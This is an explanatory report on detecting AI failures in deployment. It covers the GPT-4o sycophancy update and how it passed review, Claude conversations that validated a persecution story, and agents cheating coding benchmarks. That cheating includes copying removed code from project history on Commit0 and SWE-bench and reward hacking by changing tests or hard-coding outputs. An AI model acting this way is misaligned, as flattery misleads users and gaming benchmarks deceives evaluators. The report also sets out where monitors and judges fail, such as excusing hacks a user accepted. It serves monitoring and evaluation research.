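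Users who do react rarely say that anything is wrong. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants and found only 65 clicks on the dislike button and 199 complaints, but 15,110 cases of users repeating or rephrasing their previous request. These cases are harder to interpret, because the user may just want another version.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could identify dissatisfied users from what they wrote. Users reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of the English data, so a random ranking would have about that average precision. The best model scored 15 percentage points higher. Users' words therefore contain some information about their dissatisfaction, but most of what such a model flags would still be false alarms.

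A harmful answer can please the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so a search for worsening moods would tend to miss them.

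### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users seemed to like the new version, but it was sycophantic in harmful ways. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

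The review included automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The results of the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

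Experts at OpenAI also spent time talking to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between trusting its good measurements and acting on the testers' vague unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec already discouraged it, but no test in the launch process measured it. The experts came closest to detecting the failure, though they didn't name it, while the users' ratings were favorable. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and it believes this helped make the model more sycophantic. The launch review therefore relied partly on the same kind of user feedback.

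By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed GPT‑4o's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to experts' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model before release.

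The new check let OpenAI track sycophancy with a score, where lower is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning version. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so some improvement on a similar test was to be expected. Early measurements in real conversations are better evidence. In those conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the faster GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

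In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its researchers had been studying such reliance before the April update, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

### Comparing groups of transcripts

An AI agent working alone may have no user whose mood could reveal a problem. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) instead compare groups of transcripts, such as several models' attempts at the same tasks, and show a human reviewer what one group does more often than the others. They call this "unsupervised monitoring" because nobody specifies bad behaviour in advance. Unlike MOOD's detectors of unfamiliar input, which compare each conversation with the training data, Hodoscope looks for patterns across a whole group.

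Hodoscope works in four steps:

- A language model summarises what each action does and why, in about 20 words, leaving out details specific to the project.
- Another model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a program uses these to place similar actions near one another on a flat map.
- For each point on the map, the program calculates how much more common the actions of one group are there than those of the other groups.
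- It suggests an order for review that favours these distinctive regions but also spreads the choices across the map.

For K groups, with f_g(p) as the density of group g's actions at point p, the third step calculates:

- Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p), where the sum runs over the other groups h

If one model has a density of 0.08 at some point and two others have 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is 0.08 minus the others' average of 0.02, which is 0.06. A reviewer would see a red patch on the map and could click on the actions there to read them.

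Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's earlier versions were still available, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, often looked them up and copied the missing code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old versions, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models each lost about 12 percentage points.

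Agents had already used the same trick on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the trick, it identified the problem immediately. This is only one example, and they didn't test whether Claude would also flag an innocent look at a project's history after reading the description.

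The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first one that was clearly cheating. They compared Hodoscope's order with a random one in three tests, with these average results:

| Test | Share of actions that were clearly cheating | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st action | 6th action |
| ImpossibleBench (unsolvable tasks) | 1.1% | 4th action | 91st action |
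| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd action | 29th action |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. A reviewer who considered reading old versions routine, as Claude did, could miss the first example and many others. The flaw in Commit0 was new, but Zhong and colleagues already knew about the trick on SWE-bench, which probably helped them see what the red patch meant.

The method also needs a suitable comparison, because the difference disappears if all the models cheat equally often. If only one transcript contains the behaviour, there may be no visible cluster. Even the rarest cheating in these tests made up about 1% of the actions, which is more common than many failures an operator would worry about.

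### Judging transcripts side by side

A language model can also make the comparison itself. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 were benign and the rest contained reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and software engineers checked them. Language model judges assessed them either one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

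The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score, averaged over hacked and benign transcripts, of 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the "detection rate", but it doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 caught 63% of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most with groups of ten, by 34 percentage points. On single transcripts it had raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. F1 alone can't show how much of the gain came from higher sensitivity and how much from a lower threshold.

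The judges also had considerable help from their prompt, which defined reward hacking and gave four examples, including changing tests and hard-coding the expected outputs. It also told them to compare transcripts and find the outliers, which is impossible with only one transcript. If Deshpande and colleagues used the same wording for single transcripts, that instruction may have lowered the scores for them. The experiment is good evidence that comparison helps judges look for a broad, named kind of failure, but it doesn't test whether they would notice one that nobody had mentioned.

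Judges identified the type of hack more accurately when a larger share of the group was benign. This is encouraging for real traffic, where most work is presumably honest, though hacks made up 10% of even the most favourable groups. The judges also tended to excuse a hack when the user in the transcript had accepted the result, so a satisfied user can mislead a judge that reads the whole transcript as well as a search based on the user's mood.

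### From a discovery to a named check

Rare failures are hard to find even with a fairly good monitor. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a new kind of failure. A general monitor flags 40% of these conversations and 1% of the others. After reviewers discover the failure, they write a specific check for it that flags 90% of the conversations with the failure and 0.1% of the others.

| | General monitor | Named check |
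|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the failure that it flags | 40 | 90 |
| Other conversations that it flags | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Flags for each failure found | about 250 | about 12 |

Reviewers who read the general monitor's flags in random order would reach the first real case after about 245 flags on average, which would take about eight hours at two minutes per flag. Without a monitor, they would have to read about 9,900 conversations, which would take 330 hours. A sign that only doubles the chance of a failure, as worsening moods did for violations of the Model Spec, would reduce the number of conversations to roughly 5,000. That is why OpenAI's judges have to diagnose the conversations after finding them.

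Grouping similar flags could save more time, since a reviewer might notice 40 similar cases together more easily than one case among 250. But 40 cases are only 0.4% of the flags, a smaller share than the rarest cheating in the Hodoscope tests.

The improvement from naming the failure is an assumption in this example, and it doesn't always happen. Zhong and colleagues selected six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope and added them to a monitor's prompt. The original prompt already told the monitor to look for cheating and that changing tests was never acceptable. These are the hit rates when the false alarm rate is 5%:

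| Monitor | Original prompt | With six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but greatly weakened the best monitor, even though the prompt called them non-exhaustive. GPT-4o-mini's chance of ranking a cheating transcript above an honest one, a broader measure, did rise from 61.9% to 68.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular patterns, much as a list of named errors might. They tried only one set of examples, so another set might have done less harm.

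As with a checklist, running the check for a named failure as a separate request leaves the general monitor unaffected. The new check also needs testing on sound conversations that resemble the failure, because with a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 0.1%, it would flag about 50,000 of every million sound conversations instead of 1,000.

### Failures that recur and failures that do their damage once

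Low recall matters less when a failure keeps happening. If a monitor has a 40% chance of flagging each case, independently of the others, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the first five (1 − 0.6⁵). If reviewers read only a tenth of the flags, their chance of seeing any given case falls to 4%, and it takes 57 cases before they have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. That delay may be acceptable for an annoying habit such as repeated offers to continue.

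The calculation doesn't work if the monitor misses an entire kind of failure, as the guard models in MOOD did with insecure code. A search method that relies on a different sign may still find those failures.

Finding a failure after it happens doesn't help the first person it harms. The user who ran the Excel macro had already lost the data when the tone of the conversation changed. OpenAI can use that complaint to protect later users, but a failure it sees repeatedly may be a single, irreversible loss for each person affected. An agent that deletes a business's only copy of its records could do all its damage the first time.

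To prevent such damage, a monitor has to stop the action before it happens. If 100 of a million actions were harmful, the general monitor from the example would let 60 of those through and block about 10,000 sound ones. Its operator can't switch to the better check, which names the failure to look for, because nobody has seen the failure yet. Backups, limited permissions and mandatory confirmation before deletion offer some protection even when nobody recognises the failure. The judge in the Excel case criticised ChatGPT for not providing a confirmation step or a backup.

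Developers can find some failures that will recur before they release a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Auditors look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and estimate how common each would be. OpenAI also used the method to track 20 known categories of undesired behaviour. But no user has responded to the new replies, so auditors can't use a change in the user's mood to find failures.

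Developers also have to decide when they have tested enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives a procedure that runs sessions one at a time and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. The developer stops when the limit falls below a chosen level. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.

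Simpler calculations are valid only if the developer fixes the length of the test in advance. If the chance of a new kind of failure were 0.01% per session, a developer would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30,000 sessions. A planned test of that length without a new failure would therefore be reasonable evidence that the chance is lower. A developer who keeps testing until they get 30,000 clean sessions in a row can't draw the same conclusion, because anyone who tests for long enough will eventually get such a run by luck.

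Even a valid limit of 0.01% allows up to 100 sessions with a previously unseen failure in the next million, the same number as in the monitoring example. The guarantee also requires that the test sessions represent real use, or are corrected for known differences, and that someone recognises each failure when it occurs. It covers how often new failures happen but not how much harm they do, so a badly formatted table counts the same as a deleted database unless the developer counts only serious failures.
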